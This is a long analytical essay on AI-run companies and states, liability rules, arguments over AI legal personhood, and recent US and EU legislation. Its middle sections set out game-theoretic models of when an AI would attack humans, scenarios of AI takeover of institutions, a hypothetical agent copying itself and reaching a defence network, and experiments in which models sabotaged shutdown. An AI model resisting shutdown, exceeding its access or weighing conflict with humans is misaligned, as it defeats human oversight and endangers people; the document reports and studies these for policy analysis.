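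Other rights are narrower in Europe. In 1979 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, decided that a profit-making company could not rely on freedom of conscience and religion. Hobby Lobby's claim would have failed under that rule, although its owners, the Greens, might have complained as individuals. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. It accepted that rich groups could distort public debate, an argument close to the one the majority rejected in *Citizens United*. European states therefore have more freedom than the United States to keep an AI-run company's money out of elections.

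### Who pays for $10 million of harm

Suppose an AI-controlled entity with $1 million in assets destroys a hospital's records, causing $10 million of harm. The table shows who would pay under different rules, assuming the entity has no other debts.

| Rule | Entity pays | Insurer or guarantor pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability only | $1 million | Nothing | $9 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
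| Compulsory insurance of $10 million | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |
| Human guarantor with $2 million | $1 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Human guarantor with $20 million | $1 million | $9 million | Nothing |

Under limited liability, the victims would recover 10 percent of what they are owed, or 4 percent if a bank had a prior claim to $600,000 of the assets. They could also sue the software's developer or the founder, but they would normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault. A human-run company with the same assets would usually leave the same shortfall.

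Limited liability also gives the entity too little reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Say the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and precautions costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the precautions are worth buying. But the entity can lose only its own $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year, and a program that maximised profit would skip the precautions.

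Insurance can correct this if the insurer understands the risk. Full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year without the precautions and much less with them, so the program would save money by taking them. An insurer might also refuse to cover software it could not assess, which would close the business before it hurt anyone. But policies usually exclude deliberate harm, and insurers and victims would argue over what "deliberate" means when no human made the decision.

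A guarantor has to pay whatever the entity can't. The rule works only if officials check that the guarantor has money, because otherwise founders would hire someone with no assets. A wealthy guarantor would want to watch the program closely and be able to stop it, which would put a human back in control. Few people would accept the job, so some useful businesses might never open. A sensible combination would be insurance for ordinary accidents and a guarantor for what the insurer excludes.

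### When AI runs a state

A state can make laws, sign treaties and claim immunity in other countries' courts. These rights belong to the state, and its government uses them much as managers use a company's rights. If a cabinet did whatever software decided, the software would control how the state used powers that no company has.

The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which the United States and Latin American countries signed. It requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A country whose government gradually handed its decisions to AI would keep its people and borders. It would also still have a government, in the sense of an authority that keeps order. The convention does not require the members of a government to be human, presumably because the drafters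 did not consider any other possibility. Existing states also seldom lose their status. Somalia, for example, remained a state through many years without an effective central government.

A state's capacity to deal with other states depends on its independence. Most countries refused to recognise Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-eastern China in 1932, because they regarded it as a puppet state. Countries might also refuse to recognise a state run by software controlled from abroad, for example by a foreign company.

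Founding its own state would be much harder for an AI system. In 1978 a German court rejected the statehood of Sealand, a former British military platform in the North Sea. The court held that a man-made platform was not territory and that the few people there did not form a national community. The same reasoning would rule out a platform full of servers.

Treaties still need a human signature in practice. The Vienna Convention of 1969 provides for a "person" to represent a state and lets presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers sign without special papers. But a treaty would bind the country even if the minister signed it without reading it, and a later government might be unable to escape it. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then US chief justice, arbitrated a dispute over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917. Taft held that Tinoco's government could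 bind the country although Britain had never recognised it. But he rejected a bank's claim for money it knew Tinoco would take for himself. People who regained control from an AI-run government might likewise inherit most of its debts.

Foreign courts generally can't judge a state's sovereign acts, such as policing, but in many countries they can hear disputes about its commercial deals. A company that sold chips to an AI-run ministry could therefore sue for payment. A tourist mistreated by the country's automated police probably couldn't sue the state in the tourist's home courts. The International Criminal Court tries only humans, so if software ordered a massacre, prosecutors would have to charge the officials who approved or carried out the order, and there might be very few of them.

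Other states can refuse to recognise a state's government while accepting that the state still exists. The government can then lose embassies and money. In a dispute over about $2 billion of Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that British courts had to accept the British government's choice of Venezuelan president. Foreign governments could likewise refuse to recognise an AI system that took over after a coup.

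Non-recognition would be much less useful against a government that gradually delegated its decisions to AI. The same elected ministers would still sign those decisions, and no event would force other governments to choose whom to recognise. To withhold recognition, they would have to accuse a friendly country of letting AI govern it, perhaps while relying on similar AI themselves. Conditions agreed in advance might work better. The European Union already requires new members to be democracies, and it could also require proof that humans can overrule AI in government. Albania, which wants to join, would have a strong reason to comply.

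### What people would keep

Employees of an AI-run company would keep their rights to the minimum wage, to protection from discrimination and to join a union, because employers must respect these rights whoever makes the company's decisions. They could also strike, though a strike would do less damage if software did most of the work. In the European Union, people can often demand human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, for example when software rejects their loan application. A company with no humans would have to hire someone to provide it, and this would do little to protect people if that person could not change the decision.

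People would also keep their votes, but companies could dilute them in a few places. Some towns in Delaware let companies that own property vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of different companies, and the city later changed its rules. Where such rules remain, a program that can form companies cheaply could cast even more votes if it can buy enough property. Yampolskiy warns that giving the vote to systems that can copy themselves would make human votes meaningless, and giving each company a vote would have nearly the same effect.

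In a state run by AI, citizens would keep the rights in their constitution and in treaties their country had joined, because a change of government does not cancel either. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees genuine periodic elections, and the UN committee that monitors it concluded in 1997 that members cannot withdraw. Elections would still give people real power if the winners could replace or overrule the software. Otherwise, voters would only be choosing the officials who formally approve the software's decisions. A citizen could challenge a decision in court, but if she won, she would still need officials who were willing to carry out the judge's order and able to do so without the software.

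## Arguments over giving AI systems rights of their own

Quayside, the imaginary storage company with no human owner, can own servers and sue its customers, but the program that runs it can do neither in its own name. Some lawyers and philosophers think AI systems should have rights of their own. A few mainly want to protect humans, others want to make AI easier to regulate, and others think an AI system might one day be able to suffer. Opponents say such rights would let companies escape liability and could make a dangerous system very hard to switch off.

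### Solum's two tests

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked what the law should do if someone wanted to appoint an AI system as a trustee, or if an AI system claimed rights under the US Constitution. He acknowledged that no program of the time deserved to be considered for trusteeship or constitutional rights. He hoped that a legal setting would give a practical focus to the philosophical dispute over whether machines can think.

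The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer cannot think merely by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside believe somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes. Solum asked what practical difference this lack of understanding would make.

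A trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 for her grandson's education and appoints an AI system to invest it and pay his fees. If it invests well and pays on time, the grandson has little reason to care whether it understands what a university is. He would care who compensates him if it loses the money, and Solum suggested that the AI could carry insurance. The case is harder if the grandson leaves university and asks for the money to train as a baker, because the AI then has to judge what his grandmother would have wanted. But people can still check the quality of its decisions without settling whether it thinks.

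In the other test, an AI system claims an individual's constitutional rights. It might argue, for example, that the ban on slavery forbids anyone from owning it. Searle's doubt matters more here, because such rights exist largely for the holder's own sake. If nothing matters to the system, its owner does not wrong it by deleting it. Solum concluded that people would have very good reason to treat AI systems as persons if the systems behaved like persons and the processes behind that behaviour resembled those of a human mind.

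Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, separates being valuable for one's own sake from being able to act in law. An AI system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. In Kurki's view, an AI system that feels nothing could still make contracts, provided the people dealing with it could rely on it to adjust its behaviour to the terms it had signed.

### Rights as protection against conflict

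Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns systems that can plan, that have goals at least partly different from what humans want, and that would have some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of success.

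Under present law, such a system is its maker's property. If it shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to replace it. A replaced system can't pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, governments will probably help the company. Salib and Goldstein reduce this conflict to a game between "humans" and "AIs", in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans means shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. An attack by the AI means stopping humans from pursuing their own goals, preferably permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

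| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

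An obvious right to offer AI systems is a right not to be deleted. It would legally protect an AI from the worst thing humans could do to it, but they could still make it work almost entirely for them, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The right transfers a payoff of 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it does not fight back. The AI now gets more from obeying (1,500) than from attacking (1,000), and humans get more from exploiting it (3,500) than from ignoring it (3,000). This outcome is stable and avoids a war, but oddly, the AI would do best by attacking humans if they stopped exploiting it.

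The result also depends on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by ignoring it. No transfer works unless a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Humans would also be tempted to cancel the right later, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their own share. An AI that expected this would have the same incentives as in the first game.

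Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a drug for a hospital in return for computing time. A property right would let it keep the computing time, and a right to sue would protect it from theft or broken promises. Courts can enforce millions of small contracts like this, and a war would end the income from all of them, which gives both sides a reason to avoid one. A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to go to court.

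A small calculation shows how this changes the game. The trade figures are illustrative and not Salib and Goldstein's. Suppose trade gives each side 200 a year for as long as both survive, and each values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain today. All future trade is then worth

200 / (1 − 0.95) = 4,000

to each side, so peace is worth 7,000 instead of 3,000.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
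|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | 7,000 / 7,000 |

Neither side now wants to attack a partner that is trading peacefully. But mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. With these numbers, each side should trade if it thinks the chance of an attack is below two-thirds. If all future trade were worth only 2,400, the chance would have to be below about 29%. Property and contract rights make peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights are not a complete solution.

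### An AI that expects to win

Salib and Goldstein leave out AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity because they think law can do little about them. The 5,000 they assign to a one-sided attack already accounts for damage and the risk of defeat. Suppose instead that a victorious AI would keep resources worth 9,000, a defeated one would get nothing, and trade is worth 7,000. Attacking is then the better choice once the AI's chance of winning exceeds 7,000/9,000, or about 78%. Rights could restrain an AI system that put its chances at 50%, but not one that was nearly certain of winning.

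An AI system could also start below that threshold and pass it later, perhaps by buying computers with its earnings. Humans who saw this coming might attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein cite this danger, which political scientists call the Thucydides trap, as a reason a bare right not to be deleted would fail. They think trade avoids it because both sides gain. That seems too optimistic if the AI's power keeps growing, since the promise of trade next year is worth little to a side that expects a war before then.

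They reply that even a very capable AI could want human partners for a long time, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs. It could inspect a warehouse roof in one hour, while a human would need four hours and charge $50 an hour. The AI would still save $800 by hiring the human, because it would pay $200 to free up an hour worth $1,000. But this assumes that the AI can't easily copy itself. If another copy costs $30 an hour to run, the AI will send a copy unless the human charges less than $7.50 an hour. So although comparative advantage may guarantee some trade, it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on.

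The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this by suggesting that copies of the first very capable system might share goals and act together. The broken cartels in Andon Labs' vending tests suggest that AI systems with separate goals would not act as one side. If so, a general war is less likely, but a truce with most AI systems would not bind the rest. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, finds almost no other formal models of conflict between humans and AI, so the choice of players and payoffs has had little testing.

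### Rights as an administrative tool

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and his colleagues instead treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign in whatever combination solves a practical problem, without first deciding whether an AI system is conscious. Maritime law already does something similar with ships, though nobody thinks a ship has interests. If a ship damages a harbour and the ship's owner is abroad, the harbour company can often bring its claim against the ship, which a court can seize. A legislature could likewise let an AI system sign contracts, and require a fund that a court could seize, without giving the system a vote or protection from deletion.

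Officials have to identify an AI system before they can penalise it. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel, describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a householder asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

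The investigators have two problems. The first is thin identity, or which human is behind an act. The second is thick identity, or which AI system is the same agent over time, with goals stable enough for a penalty to influence them. (Brakel uses "thin" and "thick" to describe how many rights come with personhood.) Thin identity would be enough if some human could always prevent the harm. But if an employee of Walmart went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart, it would punish a company that may have had no way of knowing, and not the employee, who could easily have stopped himself. *How to Count AIs* argues that AI agents will often be in the employee's position.

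Its solution is the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The human owners register the company under their own names, and any sale of it takes effect only when they record it publicly.
2. They give a digital key to an AI manager. Whatever the manager does with the key counts legally as the company's act.
3. The manager can issue weaker keys to other agents. One might let an agent spend up to $100, and another might only let it read the network settings.
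4. A bank or supplier checks the key before dealing with the agent. It doesn't need to know whether it dealt with the same agent yesterday.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the keys back to the company and its owners. The company can't argue that an agent exceeded its authority.

The ownership register supplies thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the company would hold both. A manager therefore has a reason to share its keys only with agents with the same goals. Companies with careless managers will lose their money and disappear. Eventually, each surviving company should behave like a single agent, even if nobody can say how many AI systems it contains.

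Courts could make the company pay damages, confiscate its property or dissolve it. The owners would normally have limited liability, except in cases of fraud or too little capital. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI system is anything like fining a person, but it may not need to be for the penalty to deter. Kurki points out that an AI system does not need fear or self-interest to avoid a penalty, as long as it recognises that the penalty would get in the way of its goals. It is not known whether real agents would respond this way. The vending tests do not show this, because the simulated management never punished anyone.

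A weakness of the plan appears in one of its footnotes. Human owners could take all the company's money as dividends and close it. If the AI manager expects this, the money is never really at its disposal, and a fine hurts only the owners. *How to Count AIs* suggests that owners might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals, though they would presumably do so only if it raised their profits. Under the rights proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by contrast, the AI system itself would keep what it earned. Making it easier for owners to empty the company protects them from its manager, but it also gives the manager less to lose by breaking the law.

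Short-lived agents are another problem, because one that exists for 20 minutes to find a cheap supplier may have no stake in what happens to the company next year. The register would also need stricter identity checks than those LoPucki describes at firms that set up companies.

An AI manager might also behave well for years, then turn against humans once it was rich enough. *How to Count AIs* replies that a court could confiscate property it held openly, and that other algorithmic corporations would want to stop a rogue because they profit from an orderly market. The second defence would be much weaker if most of those corporations ran on the same model and shared its blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did.

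### Rights for the sake of the AI

A being has moral status if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters for its own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog and not only its owner. If an AI system could suffer, people would have a reason to protect it even if doing so made their own lives no safer or easier. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Some theories attribute it to the right flow of information, which a computer might achieve, while others tie it to physical processes in living brains.

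The law could protect an AI system without making it a legal person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. The robots would have some rights but, like dogs, would still be property. They would come closer to personhood if nobody could own them and trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide. AI companies can also take small precautions without any law. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its retired models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown could be dangerous. Keeping the weights costs little and gives the models no power.

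It is hard to tell whether an AI system has interests. More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic retired it, according to Brakel, and in early 2026 users campaigned to save OpenAI's 4o model. These events show that people grew attached to the models, but they don't show that the models suffered. Even a model's own plea is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who beg for their lives. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, repeats two other writers' warning about the "android fallacy", the temptation to see a moral agent in anything that behaves socially. But people could also make the opposite mistake and overlook interests that an AI does have, especially if they profited from its work.

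Dominance is no evidence of moral status either. An AI system that came to run a ministry would have shown that it could plan and get people to comply, but not that it had experiences. The East India Company ruled Bengal although it could not feel anything, and a newborn has full moral status but no power. Consciousness might help with planning, in which case very capable systems would be more likely to have it. But the evidence for that would come from how a system works, and the same program would have the same moral status whether it ran a ministry or sorted photographs.

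Protecting AI systems in case they can suffer becomes more demanding as the number of copies grows. If each of 100 million copies has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number that can suffer is one million. A company could then create enormous moral claims by renting more computers. One answer is to limit how many copies companies may run until scientists better understand whether AI systems can suffer.

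Salib and Goldstein advise people who care about AI welfare to emphasize moral status less. They think that rights to own and trade would be easier to win and would also help AI systems that turned out to have interests. This may be true of systems that have something to sell. A system that could suffer but had nothing anyone wanted to buy would gain little from a right to make contracts. Animals are in that position, which is why they need laws against cruelty.

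### The case for refusal

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made an influential case against AI personhood in 2017. They accepted that legislators could make an AI system a legal person but thought they shouldn't, mainly because people would use it to avoid liability. Chesterman cites them for the example of a self-driving car with legal personality. If the car injured a cyclist, the manufacturer could tell her to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay her.

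Governments have used a separate legal person in much the same way. The International Tin Council, which member states used to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's House of Lords held that the member states did not have to pay, because the council was a separate legal person. The creditors later had to settle for part of the money. Brakel fears a worse case, in which an army blames a war crime on its AI weapons.

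Chesterman concludes that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He would instead require companies to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems and have money available for accidents. If necessary, he would allow companies built around AI systems, under the same limited liability rules as other companies.

Making companies pay for all the harm their AI agents do deals with most of the liability problem without any new rights. Defenders of AI liability argue that penalties on humans are pointless when no human could have prevented the harm. But even a company that can't prevent a particular accident can decide how many agents to use and for what, and it will use fewer of them where they are dangerous if it has to pay for the harm.

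Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, objects that giving AI models rights could eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He told The Guardian in December 2025 that models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments. He also worried that people would make bad decisions because they felt that a chatbot was conscious.

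Some of the evidence comes from Palisade Research, which tested whether AI models would let someone shut them down. *How to Count AIs* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when the researchers wrote that this was the only copy and would never run again. These results show that models can resist shutdown in a test, but not why. The effect of small changes in wording suggests that a model may partly be imitating situations described in its training data, though its resistance would still be a problem for an engineer trying to turn it off.

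Bengio's warning applies most directly to a right not to be deleted. A legislature could give an AI system property and contract rights and still let courts order its shutdown. Even then, a system with its own money could rent computers in another country and hire lawyers to fight the order, so the rights would make shutdown harder.

Denying AI systems rights also has a weakness, because it does nothing to stop a system that can already resist. If Salib and Goldstein are right about the payoffs, it leaves both sides in the situation shown in the first table, where each does best by attacking. Denying rights is safe only if companies build systems that they can reliably control or whose goals match what people want. Salib and Goldstein say that banning other systems might be wise, but they doubt that governments could manage it. People who reject AI rights on safety grounds therefore have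 more reason than most to support limits on what companies may build.

### Voting and copies

An AI system could have moral status or own property without being able to vote, as children and foreign residents already do. Brakel argues that voting poses a particular difficulty because "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. About 11,000 people voted in the Cheyenne mayoral contest in which Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. If each copy of a chatbot had a vote, a company could outvote all those voters by running 12,000 copies for an afternoon.

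Counting models instead of copies wouldn't solve this, because a developer could train thousands of slightly different models. Giving each algorithmic corporation a vote would revive the problem that Newark, Delaware, had when it let companies vote. A legislature could reserve a fixed share of its seats, perhaps 5%, for members whom AI systems elect, so that making more copies wouldn't win more seats. But a company that trains a system strongly influences its opinions, so the company might in effect control the seats. This would be a problem even if the systems were conscious and deserved representation.

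Property rights are less vulnerable to copying. If an AI system with $1 million copies itself, the two still have only $1 million between them. Rights that depend on a headcount are the dangerous ones, including a basic income or the number of House seats each US state gets. Free speech is somewhere in between. A copy's speech adds no vote, but Brakel points out that AI systems can produce speech with almost no effort, so protected AI speech could flood public debate. He also expects AI systems with free speech rights to sue over even modest rules, such as a requirement to label what they write.

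### Whether rights would come before power

Legal rights have sometimes come before power and sometimes after it. The Dutch East India Company received its charter before it had an empire. The English East India Company defeated Bengal's ruler before it obtained the right to collect taxes there.

An AI system that already controlled institutions could obtain recognition fairly easily. It could draft a bill for a minister to sponsor, or pay for a lawsuit on behalf of a system that the public liked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) criticizes the idea of AI personhood but still expects it to gain some political recognition eventually, partly because law develops by analogy and lawyers could build on the rights of business corporations.

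An AI system that controlled a company or state might not need legal recognition, because it could already use that company's or state's rights. A system would gain most from rights of its own if a human owner could still delete it or take its profits. The systems with the best reason to seek personhood may therefore be fairly powerful ones that people can still stop.

Granting an AI system rights early could speed its rise by removing its human owners, who can limit an AI-run company's growth by taking out its profits. If the system owned itself, only taxes or competition would slow it down. The algorithmic corporation keeps human owners, so it is safer in this respect, but it gives the AI less reason to cooperate.

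If the safety argument is right, waiting is also risky. Rights can change a system's behaviour only while it is strong enough to be dangerous but still unsure it would win a conflict with humans. Nobody knows how long AI systems will stay in that range, and legislatures often take years to pass a law. By the time a parliament agreed on property rights for AI, the systems might be too strong for those rights to change their behaviour.

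A legislature could start small, for example by letting an AI system own up to $1 million under a licence that it had to renew every year. Officials would learn how the system behaved and could refuse renewal if it behaved badly. But a system that expected them to refuse would have little reason to remain peaceful until then. A permanent right would be more convincing to the AI, but humans would find it much harder to take back if it proved to be a mistake. Chesterman expects that people may eventually lose the choice, and that the question will then be whether AI systems recognise human beings.

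## What legislatures have done about AI personhood

Legislatures that have voted on AI personhood have mostly rejected it. Three US states have passed laws against it, and the European Parliament dropped the idea less than four years after suggesting it. Argentina's government, by contrast, has proposed a bill to recognise companies that operate without employees. Most of the American measures address whether an AI system can be a legal person, and only a few address whether an AI system can run a legal person, such as a company.

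### "Electronic persons" in Europe

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Parliament can't propose EU laws, so it asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people injured by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a new legal status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

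The proposal dealt more with liability for damage than with rights. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and she is entitled to €50,000. If the robot were an electronic person, it would owe her the money, but because a robot has no money, she could collect only from an insurer or a fund. The same insurer could pay her if the robot were ordinary property. The new status therefore added little to the other options on the Parliament's list.

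In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law, ethics and business opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that the idea overrated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood fitted. Treating robots as persons in the way humans are would give them a claim to human rights, while companies have people who represent and direct them, and trusts have human trustees. The contrast with companies is weaker than it was in 2018, because software can now direct much of a company's daily business, but it is still unclear who would answer for a robot with nobody behind it.

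The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published that month. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It kept the part of the 2017 plan meant to compensate victims, asking for strict liability and compulsory insurance for people who operate high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 likewise places its duties on the companies and people who supply or use AI.

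### Three short American laws

Idaho was the first US state to act, with a 2022 law that denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in any of 11 categories, which include AI, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

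Some of the bills that copied Utah's list were not aimed mainly at AI. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative, Hunter Abell, introduced a bill against personhood for nonhuman entities, which he called a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, describes these events in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review. He found the same 11 categories in bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah. Legislators who vote for such a bill may be acting more on their views about rivers than on their views about AI.

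None of these three laws stops software from running a company. Quayside, the imaginary storage company with no human owner, is a legal person, but the program that runs it is not. A judge in Utah could decide that registering such a company amounts to recognising the program, but the law's wording doesn't require that. A researcher told CNA that Utah has also set up a legal framework in which businesses can experiment with AI. The state's legislators evidently saw no conflict between denying AI personhood and encouraging companies to use it.

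### Bills that go further

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is much more detailed. It would treat AI systems as "nonsentient entities" for all purposes under Ohio law and bar them from being persons, spouses or owners of property. It would also bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a "similar role", and would void any such appointment. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* has nearly the same clauses.

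The table compares these bills with the three laws already in force, and shows what each rule would do to Quayside.

| Rule | Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Ohio and Missouri bills | Effect on Quayside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not a legal person | Yes | Yes | None, because the company is the legal person |
| AI is not conscious | No | Yes | None |
| AI can't be an officer, director or manager | No | Yes | Could invalidate the program's authority, but the founder has ways around it |
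| AI can't own property | Not separately | Yes | None, because the company owns everything |
| Owners must supervise their AI | No | Yes | Unclear, because the company may itself be the owner |
| Victims can sometimes reach the people or companies behind an AI business | No | Yes | May deter the founder, but doesn't remove the program |

The ban on AI managers is the only rule in the table aimed at who runs a company. It would clearly invalidate an appointment like Tang Yu's as a chief executive at NetDragon. It might also apply to Luna if Andon Market were in Ohio. In company law, "manager" usually means someone who runs an LLC, but the bill doesn't define the word, so a court could apply it to a shop manager.

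Quayside's founder wrote an operating agreement under which the company does what the program decides, but she didn't appoint the program to any office. An Ohio judge could say that a program with that much power serves in a role similar to a manager's, and this seems the most natural reading. The founder could make the case harder by naming a human manager and binding him by contract to follow the program's recommendations. The program would then only advise on paper, although the company would be at level 3 of the control scale, where a human signs and software decides.

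She could also register Quayside in another state. American courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it. The Ohio bill covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" without specifying whether that includes companies formed in other states. The conflict would be greatest with Delaware, where the draft bill for "artificial intelligence companies" treats an AI agent as a manager. If both bills passed, an Ohio court might have to decide whether to recognize an AI manager that Delaware law allows.

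The property clause denies that an AI system is a legal entity capable of owning or "controlling" property, but a company could still let software make payments from the company's own account. The next clause attributes all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator may be three different people. Luna ran on a model from Anthropic in a shop that Andon Labs opened, so on a literal reading Anthropic could have a claim to the shop's candles. A judge would surely avoid that result, but the clause could still lead to disputes over ownership.

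The bill would require owners to maintain "proper oversight" of any AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. It defines an owner as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. Quayside operates its own program, so the duty to supervise the program might fall on a company that consists only of the program. If the founder wrote the program herself, she might also be liable as its creator, even after she has left. Because that liability would cost her money, it would be a stronger deterrent than the ban on AI managers.

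The two bills differ on when victims can collect from the people or companies behind an AI business. Both list three situations: somebody deliberately left the business with too little money to pay damages, used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or directly controlled the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. Under Missouri's bill, a court "may" hold those behind the business liable in these situations if the AI causes significant harm. Under Ohio's, they are not liable for violations of the new rules unless the victim proves one of the three. If an AI-run company with $1 million destroyed hospital records worth $10 million, the hospital would therefore have to prove something about the owner's intentions or conduct to recover the other $9 million.

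The Ohio bill shows some signs of haste. Its definition of AI includes software that solves problems by "rules-based logic", which could describe an ordinary payroll program. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's own summary, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

A legislature that wanted to keep humans in charge could write a more direct rule, requiring every company to have at least one human who can change or stop the software that runs it and voiding any contract that takes this power away. The rule would apply to Quayside whatever title its program had, but it couldn't make the human use the power.

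### How far the bills have got

Rost counted at least nine states that had passed or considered such laws by spring 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it can't become law unless the state Senate also passes it. Rost described bills in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending. The regular sessions in the last four states ended by late May, and any bill that had not passed by then would have to start again. Ohio's HB 469 will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of December 2026, when the state's two-year session ends.

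The federal government might also object to some of these measures. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that opposed state-by-state regulation of AI and told the commerce secretary to identify burdensome state laws. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* notes that the order didn't mention personhood. A law that only denies AI personhood is an unlikely target because it puts no burden on companies, but the supervision and reporting duties in the Ohio bill are more likely to draw an objection.

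### What the sponsors are worried about

Sponsors have given different reasons for similar bills. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He mentioned people who try to marry AI companions, but his main concern was that companies would blame accidents on their software. Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood. When asked how he knew AI would never have inner experiences, the sponsor of the Ohio bill answered "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his image.

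Maynard's worry is legitimate, but it concerns something that has hardly happened yet. Two law professors SAN interviewed saw the same danger, but one, Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, thought states had a more urgent problem. Some states haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and different liability rules apply to each. Settling that would help a family suing over a chatbot's advice this year more than a ban on AI personhood would.

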